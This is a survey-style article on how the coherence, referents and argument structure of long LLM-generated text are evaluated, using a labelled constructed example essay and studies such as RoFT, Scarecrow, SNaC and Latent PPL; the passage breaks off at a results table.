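# Evaluating the discourse quality of long generated passages: themes, referents and argument

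## What holds a long passage together, and who can judge it

Discourse quality is how well a text works beyond the single sentence, including whether its parts keep to a subject, whether a reader can tell who "she" is ten pages on, and whether the ending follows from the beginning. Teachers and editors have long judged it by reading. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have also built programs that measure parts of it, for uses such as essay grading. Large language models have raised the problem in a new form because they can write documents of many thousands of words themselves. In *Which course?*, an account of a university course on discourse and text generation, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that these models are fluent on the surface but often still struggle with consistency across a whole text.

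The passage below is a constructed example: a short essay about an invented town, with deliberate faults.

> Wenmouth should keep its ferry. The crossing takes twelve minutes, and the road round the estuary takes fifty.
>
> Ruth Pell has run the ferry since 2009, and her sister Joan keeps the accounts. On a winter weekday the boat carries about ninety people, many of them on their way to the hospital on the far bank.
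>
> Last year the council paid a consultant to study the cost of the service, and the consultant wrote to both sisters. She replied that the figures left out the hospital traffic.
>
> The estuary has other attractions. Curlews feed on the mud at low tide, and photographers drive for hours to see them.
>
> Photography has changed a great deal in thirty years. A modern camera takes twenty pictures a second, and few people ever print one.
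>
> For these reasons the council is right to close the ferry. The road, after all, is the quicker way to the hospital.

Each of the twelve sentences is grammatical and plausible on its own, but together they do not form a coherent passage. The topic shifts from the ferry to birds by the fourth paragraph and to cameras by the fifth. "She" could refer to Ruth or Joan. The first paragraph recommends keeping the ferry, but the last recommends closing it. The last paragraph's remark about the road logically contradicts the opening's figures of twelve and fifty minutes, since both cannot be true of the same town.

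### Cohesion and coherence

The essay holds together well in its wording. "The boat" points back to "the ferry", "her" to Ruth Pell, and "photography" to "photographers". Linguists call such links cohesion. *Referential Cohesion in Academic Writing* (Jenei, 2024) follows Michael Halliday and Ruqaiya Hasan's 1976 scheme, in which a tie exists where a reader needs one element of the text to interpret another. The scheme has five types of tie for English: reference (a pronoun for a name), substitution ("I'll take one"), ellipsis (words the writer leaves out and the reader supplies), conjunction ("but", "then") and lexical cohesion (repeating a word or using a related one).

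A text is coherent if a reader can take its parts together as one consistent, connected whole. A text can have plenty of ties and still not be coherent. Notes from the MIT Media Lab on the linguists Gillian Brown and George Yule include a chain of sentences that moves from a black car to Black English, from a discussion of Black English to a discussion between presidents, and from "last week" to the remark that a week has seven days. Each sentence picks up a word from the one before, but together they make no sense. The ferry essay drifts towards cameras in the same way, but more slowly.

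Jurafsky and Martin's widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), distinguishes local coherence, between neighbouring sentences, from global coherence, across the whole document. It attributes local coherence to meaningful relations between sentences, a steady focus on the same people and things, and a shared topic. Global coherence depends more on the kind of document. A folktale follows a usual order of events, a scientific article presents methods and results, and a persuasive essay supports a claim with reasons. Most neighbouring sentences in the ferry essay are locally coherent.

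A theme is a subject or idea that runs through a text and that its parts develop. The theme here is whether Wenmouth should keep its ferry, and the writer loses it by easy steps. A measure that looks only at neighbours will tend to miss this. One early formula, which Jurafsky and Martin credit to Foltz and colleagues in 1998, turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averages the similarity of each sentence to the next:

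coherence(T) = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ cos(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

Here n is the number of sentences, and cos is close to 1 for two sentences with similar meanings. No single step of the drift lowers that average much. Comparing the tenth sentence, which is about cameras, with the first would probably reveal the drift.

### People and things, relations, arguments

A referent is the person, thing or event that an expression stands for. A coreference chain is all the expressions in a text that stand for the same referent, in order. The ferry's chain is "its ferry", "the ferry", "the boat", "the service", "the ferry", with a gap of two paragraphs about the birds and cameras. Ruth's chain starts with "Ruth Pell" and "her", but it is unclear whether "She" belongs to it. Centering Theory, which Barbara Grosz and colleagues published in 1995, explains local coherence through this kind of tracking. Under the theory,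 each sentence has one referent at the centre of attention, and a text that keeps the same centre reads as more coherent than one that keeps switching.

A discourse relation is the logical or rhetorical link between two stretches of text, such as cause, contrast or elaboration. The best-known inventory of these relations comes from rhetorical structure theory, which William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out in 1987. Most of its relations join a nucleus, the more central unit, to a satellite, which readers generally need the nucleus to interpret. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the evidence relation with "Kevin must be here. His car is parked outside." The first sentence is the nucleus and the second is the satellite. The ferry essay likewise opens with a recommendation, followed by travel times as evidence for it. Analysts join these units into larger ones until a single tree covers the whole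 document. An analyst who tried this on the ferry essay would find no good place in the tree for the paragraph about cameras.

Discourse relations and referents can fail separately. Liu and Strube (2025), in *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment*, describe a short text about a man named John and a strike, which ends with John failing to reach the airport. If "Maria" replaced "John" in the last sentence, the relation of result might still hold, but the reader would lose track of the protagonist.

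Argument structure is the main argument of a text, its supporting sub-arguments, and the links between them. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) defines the main argument as the overall claim an essay defends, and a sub-argument as a supporting claim, a piece of evidence, a warrant or a qualification that develops it. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2016) annotates this structure as trees in 402 essays, where premises support or attack claims and the claims relate to one major claim.

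Writers leave out the warrant, the general rule that justifies the step from a fact to a conclusion, more often than any other part of an argument. In the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's stock example, which *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) takes up, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the ground is that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject. The ferry essay's unstated warrant is roughly that a town should keep its fastest route to the hospital. The conclusion still relies on that warrant, but the writer has reversed the fact about which route is faster, so the recommendation has flipped. Jurafsky and Martin point out that arguments are much less local than other relations, with one main claim and premises spread through the text, so a check on adjacent sentences is unlikely to catch a reversal like this.

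### Continuations, and what word-level scores miss

To test a model for such failures, researchers often give it a prefix, the opening part of a document, and compare the continuation it writes with the author's ending. In *Narrative Flattening*, for example, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) truncated short stories at 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent of their length.

A base model has been trained only to predict text, so it can carry on directly from the prefix. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant through supervised training on examples of good answers, optimisation towards the answers that raters prefer, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. An assistant usually needs an instruction to continue the text, wrapped in the format of a conversation. A comparison between the two therefore mixes the effect of the training with the effect of the request, as Li and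 Zhu's team acknowledge about the first step of their comparison.

The cheapest way to score a continuation is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word; lower means better prediction. For a text of N words, *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) gives the usual formula:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

The term p is the probability that the scoring model assigned to each word, given all the words before it. If every word had a probability of 0.1, perplexity would be 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely words each time.

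Averaging hides discourse failures. If a text has 1,000 words and the scoring model gives each a probability of 0.25, its perplexity is 4. If the wrong sister's name then appears in one place, and the probability of that word falls to 0.001 while the others stay the same, perplexity rises only to about 4.02, even though a reader would be lost.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a stricter result for the toy task of copying strings of 0s and 1s. If a model of the usual transformer design copies some sequence correctly and confidently at every length, then at any sufficiently great length there is another sequence that it copies wrongly, although its perplexity on that sequence is almost as low. They tested Google's Gemma 3 4B on a string of zeros and the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the two perplexities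 converged, while the model's chance of copying the second string correctly collapsed. Copying bits is very different from writing essays, but the mechanism is the same in both, with one decisive symbol among very many easy ones.

Perplexity can also give good scores to bad text. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) found that perplexity did not line up with coherence, probably because repetitive text is easy to predict. After the same word twenty times in a row, the twenty-first is no surprise to the model. For this reason, *RangeSWA* (2026) pairs perplexity with measures of vocabulary range and repeated four-word sequences. One common metric is called "coherence", but it is the average log-probability of the continuation given the prompt, which is perplexity on a different scale with the sign reversed.

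Some evidence does favor perplexity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) covers several studies in which perplexity on long texts did not track how well models understood them, and newer ones that partly support its use. When researchers adapted a single base model, LLaMA2-7B, to long inputs by several methods, the adapted versions' perplexity on government reports correlated with their results on long-context tests. A refined version of the measure, LongPPL, counts only the words whose prediction depends on distant context, and it also tracks performance well. This supports the diagnosis that averaging causes much of the problem. However, these tests measure how well a model uses a long text it reads, not how well it writes one.

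Scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and word sequences that a generated text shares with a reference text. If the reference ending for Wenmouth is "The council should keep the ferry", then "The council should close the ferry" shares five of its six words but reverses the meaning, while "Wenmouth needs its boat" shares none and is right. An open-ended continuation also has no single correct version. Kim and colleagues compared human essays answering the same newspaper debate question and found that 65.3 per cent of the main arguments had no close match among the other writers.

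### Four ways of judging

People can read a text and rate its coherence. Liu and Strube use two collections of texts rated this way. In one, experts rated forum posts, emails and business reviews as low, medium or high in coherence. In the other, people gave scores from 1 to 5 to stories by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. More than half of the scores were 5, so they did little to distinguish the stories. A single score also doesn't show where a text goes wrong, so some researchers ask readers to mark the problem sentences instead. Both methods are slow and expensive, and more so for longer texts.

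Statistics can compare generated text with real text without a human reader. The entity grid, which Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata developed in the 2000s, is a simple example. It is a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each person or thing, and each cell records whether that person or thing is the subject, the object, in some other role, or absent. A program then counts each kind of transition from one sentence to the next. In a six-sentence text about Microsoft that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, 6 of the 75 transitions go from subject to absent, a share of 0.08. A researcher can calculate these shares for many real and generated documents and test whether the two groups differ. Because the test compares groups, it does not identify individual faulty documents, and a difference is not necessarily a defect.

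An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to rate a text or find errors in it. It is fast and can read a whole book, but its reliability depends heavily on the question. Kim and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge how much pairs of arguments overlapped. On four fine-grained labels, it agreed with one human annotator 69 per cent of the time and with another 63 per cent. When the labels were reduced to two, substantial overlap or not, it agreed with each annotator 93 per cent of the time.

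The remaining way is to plant errors and count how many a judge finds. A planted error is a mistake inserted on purpose, so that its position is known in advance, such as changing "Ruth" to "Joan" in one sentence of the ferry essay. This method grew out of the shuffle test, which Barzilay and Lapata introduced in 2005. In that test, a program sees a real document and a copy with its sentences scrambled, and must pick the original. By 2021 a program had reached 97.88 per cent on it. Yet on the collection with three levels of coherence, Liu and Strube list scores of only 58.9 and 61.2 for earlier systems from 2022 and 2023. Finding artificial errors is weak evidence that a judge can find the faults that writers and models produce by themselves.

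### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Precision is the share of a judge's flags that are correct. If a judge flags 10 passages and 6 of them contain an error, precision is 6/10 = 0.60.

Recall is the share of the actual errors that the judge finds. If a text contains 15 errors and the judge finds 6, recall is 6/15 = 0.40.

F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. With the figures above, it is 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 / (0.60 + 0.40) = 0.48.

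Kappa measures the agreement between two raters, corrected for chance, and equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two readers each call 80 of 100 paragraphs sound and 20 broken, and their labels match on 80 of the 100, observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

Precision is easier to check than recall in natural text, because someone only has to look at what the judge flagged. Recall requires a full list of the errors, which nobody has for a long document. Planting errors supplies that list but makes precision harder to measure, because a judge may be marked wrong for flagging a real flaw that nobody planted. People can check both on shorter texts. One of Kim's co-authors compared 30 human-written essays with the sub-arguments the judge had extracted, confirmed that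 all 134 were in the essays, and found no important ones missing.

Kappa also shows how far human readers can serve as the standard. Kim's two annotators reached 0.61 on the four labels and 0.80 on the two. Stab and Gurevych list earlier collections of annotated arguments with widely varying kappas, including 0.83 for 112 short German texts with no more than five argument components each and 0.43 for parts of 24 German scientific articles. The annotation schemes differed, so length and complexity may not explain all of the gap. But when trained annotators reach only 0.43, a machine's low score against one of them may be due as much to the task as to the machine.

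## Readers who look for the sentence where machine text begins or goes wrong

Researchers can find where a continuation fails by showing it to readers one sentence at a time and asking them to stop when something seems wrong. In *RoFT*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020) built a website that turns this into a game called Real or Fake Text. Each passage has ten sentences, and a human wrote the first. At some later sentence the passage may switch to a language model's continuation, which runs to the end. After each sentence, the reader either asks for the next one or says that a machine wrote the one on the screen. Saying so ends the round, and the site asks for a reason and reveals where the switch was.

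A reader who stops at the first machine-written sentence earns 5 points. Stopping n sentences later earns max(5 − n, 0), and stopping too early earns nothing. The switch can come at any sentence from the second to the tenth, or never, so a random guess among these ten answers is right one time in ten. If "never" counts as a switch just after the tenth sentence, random guesses average about 1.3 points.

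In the constructed trial below, sentences 1 to 5 stand for a person's writing and sentences 6 to 10 for a model's.

> 1. The Wenmouth ferry stopped for nine days in March while engineers replaced its gearbox.
> 2. Ruth Pell, who runs it, spent those days driving hospital patients round by road.
> 3. She made the trip four times a day, fifty minutes each way.
> 4. On the Thursday she hit a swan.
> 5. Her sister Joan rang the council every morning about the bill.
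> 6. The closure highlighted the vital role that the ferry plays in the local community.
> 7. Many residents expressed their gratitude for the dedication of the crew.
> 8. The ferry carried more passengers in those nine days than in the whole of February.
> 9. Looking ahead, the sisters remain committed to serving Wenmouth.
> 10. With the new gearbox in place, the future of the crossing looks bright.

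A reader who is suspicious of the swan stops at sentence 4 and earns no points. Another recognises the stock phrasing of sentence 6, stops there and earns 5 points. A third reads on to sentence 8, which contradicts sentence 1 because a ferry under repair cannot carry passengers, and earns 3 points. The second reader scores higher than the third, although only the third has found a contradiction.

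### Results of the game

For the pilot, Dugan and colleagues paid 200 crowd workers to judge ten news passages each. The passages began with New York Times text and continued with text from GROVER, a 2019 model trained on news. After dropping workers who failed an attention check, the team had 1,848 answers. Readers picked the exact sentence where GROVER's text began in 15.8 per cent of these, and the average answer came 1.989 sentences after it. The team concluded that such models could usually fool people for only one or two sentences. But the average mixes early stops with late ones, so it does not show how long a typical reader stayed fooled. One reader who stops three sentences early and another who stops seven late also average two late. Two people judging the same passage chose the same sentence only 18.6 per cent of the time.

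Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Real or Fake Text?*, then ran the game with students from a university course on artificial intelligence. They used four genres: news articles, amateur short stories, recipes and speeches by US presidents. Most of the continuations came from versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Those for the speeches came from CTRL, a model of similar size that accepts a topic label.

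The team collected 42,165 answers and kept 21,646 of them, covering 7,257 continuations. Some of the discarded answers came from players who had found a way to earn points without reading. Under the scoring rule, always answering "no switch" averages 1.5 points if the switches are evenly distributed, which is slightly more than random guessing earns.

Players named the exact sentence 23.4 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. When the passage contained machine text, they picked a machine-written sentence 72.3 per cent of the time. The table gives some of the mean scores that Dugan and colleagues report.

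| Rounds | Mean points out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.31 |
| All players, all rounds | 2.08 |
| Stories, GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) | 2.26 |
| Stories, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 1.65 |
| News, GPT-2 XL | 1.79 |
| Recipes, GPT-2 XL | 2.00 |
| Recipes, GPT-2 XL after further training on recipes | 2.18 |
| News, switch to an unrelated human-written article | 2.75 |

Model size made the largest difference, with text from the bigger model harder to detect. Machine text was easier to spot in recipes than in news or stories, probably because the ingredients list comes first and a later step that adds cream is suspicious if the list has none. In an extra round, however, scores for GPT-3 and GPT-2 XL did not differ significantly, although GPT-3 has about a hundred times as many parameters. Dugan and colleagues suspect that comparing the strongest models this way would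 take orders of magnitude more data.

Students who received the same course credit whatever their score did not improve as they played (a correlation of −0.06 between rounds played and score), but students who earned credit according to their points and had a detailed guide to spotting generated text did (0.42). The design cannot separate the effect of practice from that of the guide or the incentive.

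When players stopped, they chose a reason from a list, most often that the sentence broke common sense, was irrelevant to what came before, or contradicted an earlier sentence. Rounds with one of these three reasons averaged between 2.53 and 2.57 points, while rounds in which players blamed grammar averaged 1.78. For these models, then, problems of meaning were a better guide than problems of form.

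### Spotting a machine without spotting an error

In the pilot, Dugan and colleagues assumed that the worse readers are at spotting the switch to machine text, the better the model writes. But the game can mismeasure coherence, because readers can miss a break in the sense or correctly identify a coherent continuation as machine-written.

The last row of the table illustrates the first failure. In those rounds the passage jumped from one news article to another, unrelated one, and the researchers expected players to spot the jump easily. Players averaged 2.75 points, more than for any model but far below 5. A reader who sees only one sentence at a time may mistake a new subject for a new angle on the old one.

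Further training on recipes roughly halved the model's perplexity on unseen recipes, from 8.98 to 4.78, yet players detected its continuations slightly more often. Either the training did little to help the recipes make sense, or players were reacting to something else.

Programs can also find the switch without using the meaning of the text. Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues (2023), in *AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT*, trained detectors on the same passages. The best, a fine-tuned version of the 2019 language model RoBERTa, identified the exact sentence in 49.6 per cent of passages, against 22.6 per cent for the human players. The comparison favours the program, which saw all ten sentences at once. The team also made a new set of passages with continuations by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. On these, a program that used only the length of each sentence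 was right 25.7 per cent of the time, compared with 13.8 per cent for always giving the most common answer.

The detectors and the readers did poorly on different passages. When Kushnareva and colleagues left GPT-2 small out of the training data and tested on its continuations, the RoBERTa detector's score fell to 8.8 per cent, while people scored 22.5 per cent. People notice GPT-2 small's many mistakes of grammar and sense, but the detector seems to have learned to treat irregular text as human. Human stories tend to have two or three points where perplexity jumps, such as a plot twist, and the detector often wrongly placed the switch to machine text in the middle of a story written entirely by a person.

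Sentence length still helps detectors identify text from newer models. For *SenFlow*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 16,000 documents that mix human sentences with sentences by two recent models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. They filtered the inserted sentences so that perplexity would not expose them, but these still differed in length from the human ones, and detectors used the difference.

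Most people cannot tell machine text from human text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged personal self-descriptions with 50 to 52 per cent accuracy. People who use language models for writing are much better at it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave readers 300 non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong on only one article. Four readers without that experience identified 57 per cent of the machine articles but also labelled about half of the human ones as machine-written.

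The experienced readers' most common clues were words that the models use often, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", followed by formulaic structures, such as vaguely optimistic conclusions. These clues concern style, and an article can contain all of them without any contradictions or lost referents.

Readers can sometimes recognize machine-written text by its argument, even when the text is coherent. For *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, write new introductions for 76 published linguistics articles. One reader, who did not know the sources, judged 120 introductions and was right about 108, relying almost entirely on how the argument developed.

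An introduction of this kind usually sets out a field, points to a gap in it and then presents the new study. The human introductions used an average of 2.67 of these three moves, and the models' introductions averaged between 2.93 and 3.00. The most common sequence of three smaller steps appeared in 25 per cent of the human introductions and in 57 per cent of those that GPT-5.5 wrote from a basic prompt. The generated introductions were more complete than the human ones by these measures, but their regularity looked wrong. This evidence comes from one reader and one discipline, but a reader who looked only for errors would probably have done worse.

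Readers can also mistake human writing for machine text when it is incoherent. *Frankentext* (2025) describes stories stitched together from random fragments of human writing. Annotators judged 56 per cent of them likely to be AI-written, often because of abrupt shifts in tone, and complained of plots they could not follow.

The score in the boundary game therefore reflects both the style of a continuation and whether it makes sense. These cues overlapped with 2019 models, because their continuations often stopped making sense within a few sentences. With current models, a reader who finds the switch to machine text has probably recognised its style. To learn whether a continuation is coherent, researchers need to ask readers about the errors themselves.

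### Marking the errors themselves

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, had readers mark problems in text using a scheme called Scarecrow. Readers saw the first sentence of a news article and a paragraph continuing it, 80 to 145 words and punctuation marks long. The paragraph came from the original article or from one of four models (GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, GROVER or GPT-3), and the readers did not know which. They highlighted each problem, chose a category for it, rated its severity from 1 to 3 and explained it. Ten readers judged each of 1,308 paragraphs and marked 41,862 spans in all.

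The scheme has ten categories. Five concern language: grammar and usage, off-prompt, redundant, self-contradiction and incoherent. Three concern facts: bad maths, errors a reader could correct from an encyclopedia, and breaches of common sense. The other two, technical jargon and claims that a reader would need to look up, hinder the reader but aren't necessarily errors. The table shows the four categories closest to discourse quality. The counts are for GPT-3 at its standard settings. Ten readers marked each paragraph, so one flaw can count several times.

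| Category | What the reader marks | Marks per 50 paragraphs | Share of marked words that another reader also marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-prompt | Text unrelated to the opening sentence, or contradicting it | 167 | 61% |
| Redundant | Repeated words, ideas or topics | 115 | 38% |
| Incoherent | Confusing text that fits no other category | 97 | 49% |
| Self-contradiction | A conflict with something the continuation said earlier | 61 | 26% |

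Readers agree least about self-contradiction, the only one of the four that requires them to keep two places in the text in mind. When Dou and colleagues compared each reader with the other nine, about half of the words a single reader marked as self-contradictory were also marked by someone else (precision 0.51), but that reader found only 9 per cent of what the others had marked (recall 0.09). A single reader is therefore a poor guide to how many contradictions a text contains, even in one paragraph.

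Larger models produced less incoherent text, but GPT-3 drifted off the prompt about as much as the smaller models. GPT-2 small had fewer marks for self-contradiction than the bigger models, but a low count for one error can result from another. The team's explanation is that the small model's text made so little sense that it rarely stated anything clearly enough to contradict.

The readers also marked errors that were not there. With one choice of settings, GPT-3's paragraphs seemed to contain as few errors as the journalists'. One of the researchers examined 160 marked spans and estimated, after weighting by how common each type was, that 48 per cent of the marks on GPT-3's text were legitimate, against 9 per cent on the human text. By that estimate, the journalists' paragraphs had far fewer real errors. Readers who expect errors will mark some even in good prose, so raw counts exaggerate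 the errors in the better text most.

A paragraph is also too short to show whether a text loses track of a plot. In *SNaC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) studied summaries of 35 or 40 sentences, each covering a whole book or film. Two GPT-3-based models and a smaller system built on BART wrote the summaries. Readers went through them in segments of two to four sentences, judging each segment against everything before it.

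The SNaC scheme defines four types of coherence error: a new character without an introduction, a reference to an event or object not mentioned before, an abrupt change of scene, and an inconsistency. A summary of *A Tale of Two Cities*, for example, shows the first type when Charles Darnay appears on trial for treason although the text has not said who he is. The scheme also defines three types of language error: repetition, ungrammatical or nonsensical text, and a pronoun whose referent is unclear.

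Goyal and colleagues had three crowd workers annotate each of 150 book summaries, and annotated ten more themselves. The 160 summaries have about 9,600 marked spans in total. The researchers estimated around 30 coherence errors per summary, or nearly one per sentence. Most were unintroduced characters, missing references or abrupt changes of scene. These results may not apply to open-ended continuations, because a summariser has to compress a whole book. The team found almost none of these errors in stories that GPT-3 wrote freely.

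Agreement among the crowd workers varied by error type. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but allows more than two raters.

| Error in SNaC | Alpha, crowd workers | Alpha, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| New character without introduction | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Abrupt change of scene | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Inconsistency | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Missing reference | 0.10 | 0.25 |

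The figures are low partly because readers start and end their highlights in slightly different places. Treating overlapping highlights as the same raises the crowd workers' alpha to 0.21 for inconsistencies and 0.22 for missing references. Goyal and colleagues found that most errors marked by only one reader were real, so low agreement does not mean that the marks are wrong. They also recalculated agreement for Scarecrow, whose published alphas of 0.7 and above had not been corrected for chance in the usual way. The average alpha for three randomly chosen readers out of the ten was only 0.14.

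For SNaC, Goyal and colleagues also trained one set of detectors on the readers' marks and another on summaries with errors inserted by a program, for instance by deleting the sentence that introduces a character. The detectors trained on the readers' marks did better on real errors. Perplexity did worse than either set, and the entity grid performed poorly.

Dou and colleagues paid $3.50 per reading, or $35 for ten readings of one paragraph. Language models may take over some of this work. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), models with detailed guidelines agreed moderately with human annotators overall, and could match the agreement among crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test. The models marked errors in machine translations and in text generated from data, as well as propaganda techniques. None of these tasks requires following a long document.

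### One score, or one judgement per sentence

Before designing the SNaC scheme, Goyal and colleagues tried the simpler method of asking three people for a single coherence score from 1 to 5. Agreement between them (alpha) was 0.19 across 100 long summaries, compared with 0.48 for short news summaries. Although the scores were meant to measure coherence, a reader's score correlated more strongly with the number of language errors that reader had marked (−0.34) than with the number of coherence errors (−0.26), and barely at all with abrupt changes of scene.

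Maimon and Tsarfaty (2023), in *CoheSentia*, compared the two approaches. They had versions of GPT-3 write 500 short stories, averaging 6.5 sentences, and corrected the grammar and punctuation by hand so that raters would attend to coherence. Trained raters judged every story in two ways. In the holistic method, they read the whole story and scored it from 0 to 100. In the incremental method, they saw one sentence at a time, decided whether it was coherent with what came before, and chose reasons if it was not. They scored the story only at the end and could not change earlier answers.

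The raters' reasons for stopping follow three conditions for coherence that the linguist Tanya Reinhart proposed in 1980. A text needs cohesion, consistency (its sentences can all be true in one world) and relevance (its sentences bear on the topic). In one story about an unforgiving road, the fifth sentence says that "he" was angry with a friend. All three raters stopped there, partly because the story had not introduced "he" and the sentence had nothing to do with the road.

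Raters agreed more on the final score with the incremental method (alpha of 0.86 against 0.66). They also agreed closely on which sentence was the first to go wrong (0.90). Good stories scored similarly under both methods. Poor ones tended to score higher under the incremental method, perhaps because raters who study every sentence work harder to make sense of it.

Raters agreed least about loss of theme and minded it least. Alpha was 0.76 for irrelevant sentences and 0.88 for breaks in cohesion. The number of irrelevant sentences correlated at −0.44 with the final score, compared with −0.81 for breaks in cohesion. Maimon and Tsarfaty suggest that readers supply links that make a stray sentence seem relevant. If so, human readers could give a respectable score to an essay that drifts gradually, as the ferry essay does from birds to cameras.

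The incremental method introduces a bias because raters cannot go back. A sentence that puzzles them stays marked even if the next one explains it, and when two sentences contradict each other, raters always mark the later one. The stories are also far shorter than the documents that models now write. Annotators have since checked longer texts, including the 8,000- to 10,000-word stories in ConStory-Bench, but they must remember many pages to notice a contradiction.

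## Comparing the sections, references and topics of generated and real documents

Comparing documents in bulk can spare readers much of this work. Deng, Kuleshov and Rush (2022), in *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation*, reduced each document to an outline, such as the order of its sections, and calculated how common that outline is among real documents. If a model's outlines are much less common than the real ones, the model has probably not learned how such documents are organised, even if its sentences are fluent. The team generated whole articles, but the method needs only comparable collections of generated and real text, so it would also work for continuations.

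### Scoring an outline

The researchers first choose one aspect of text and a simple statistical model of it, called the critic. They then map each document to a sequence of hidden states, so called because a program has to infer them from the words, and score the sequence by its probability under the critic. Finally, they compare the average score of the generated documents with that of the real ones.

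For section order, the states are section types such as "methods" or "results". The critic gives the probability of each type given the one before it, and the researchers estimate these probabilities from real articles. The score is

T = −Σ log P(zₘ | zₘ₋₁)

Latent PPL = exp(T / M)

Here zₘ is the m-th state and M is the number of states. T is the negative log-likelihood of the states, so it is larger for less probable sequences. Latent perplexity (latent PPL) is like ordinary perplexity but is computed over sections instead of words.

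Take a medical article with four sections and these invented probabilities. (The researchers also add an end marker, which the example leaves out.)

| Transition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Start → introduction | 0.5 |
| Introduction → methods | 0.4 |
| Methods → discussion | 0.02 |
| Discussion → conclusion | 0.3 |

T is about 6.73, so Latent PPL is exp(6.73 / 4), or about 5.4. The score is high mainly because of the third transition, where the article skips its results. If a combined "results and discussion" section followed the methods instead, with probability 0.25, and the other probabilities stayed the same, Latent PPL would fall to about 2.9. One unlikely transition nearly doubles the score because the score averages over only four transitions, rather than 1,000 words.

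When a text fits only one sequence of states, its log-probability under the critic splits into two parts:

log P(text) = log P(states) + log P(words | states)

The second part is a sum over every word and usually outweighs the first, so Latent PPL keeps only the first. Each transition between sections has its own probability, so a researcher can see where an article goes wrong. In one GPT-2 article, Deng and colleagues marked a second "background" section straight after the first, and then a section on personal life where real articles usually have one on reception.

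### An invented language

Deng and colleagues tested whether a model can predict words well and still miss the larger pattern by making up a language whose pattern they knew. Each text is generated from a chain of 50 states, each one of 256 possible states. The probability of a state depends only on the one before it. Each state produces a string of 4 to 11 symbols that no other state can produce, so a program can recover the states from the text without guessing.

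The team trained a small transformer on 51,200 of these texts. For comparison, they trained a hidden semi-Markov model, which has the right kind of structure built in and only has to learn the probabilities.

| | Perplexity per symbol | Latent PPL |
|---|---|---|
| The true process | 1.99 | 44.30 |
| Hidden semi-Markov model | 2.05 | 47.24 |
| Transformer | 2.28 | 64.80 |

The transformer predicts the next symbol almost as well as the other model, yet the order of its states is much less like the real order. Perplexity ranks the two models correctly here, but the gap is only 11 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for Latent PPL. The likely reason is again that perplexity averages over all symbols, while only the choice of the next string depends on the pattern.

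The comparison was uneven because the hidden semi-Markov model had 1.61 billion parameters and trained for about a week, while the transformer had 19 million and trained for about four hours. A bigger transformer might have learned the pattern.

Later results with larger models are encouraging but answer a slightly different question. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) prompted large models with sequences from similar processes, and the models predicted the next symbol with close to the best possible accuracy. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that such models regularly outperform classical inference algorithms on the same data, and that researchers do not yet agree on how.

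Deng's transformer also predicted the next symbol well, so these results leave open whether a large model would keep to the pattern over a long text of its own. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a reason for caution in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They studied models trained on games, logic puzzles and navigation. All did well on existing tests, but the structure the researchers recovered from them was far less coherent than those tests suggested.

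### Section order in articles

For real documents, Deng and colleagues used medical papers from PubMed, scientific papers from the preprint server arXiv, and Wikipedia articles. On each collection, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small and GPT-Neo, an open model of about the same size. They trained one copy of each model on articles with section titles and another on the same articles without them. After generation, they deleted any titles and used a classifier built on the language model BERT to infer each section's type from its text alone.

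| Articles | Model | Perplexity, with titles | Perplexity, without | Latent PPL, with titles | Latent PPL, without | Latent PPL, real articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | GPT-2 small | 13.94 | 14.13 | 6.72 | 9.52 | 3.87 |
| arXiv | GPT-Neo | 12.73 | 12.85 | 9.01 | 18.64 | 3.87 |
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 small | 15.38 | 15.84 | 4.67 | 5.47 | 4.80 |
| Wikipedia | GPT-Neo | 16.35 | 16.86 | 6.48 | 10.22 | 4.80 |

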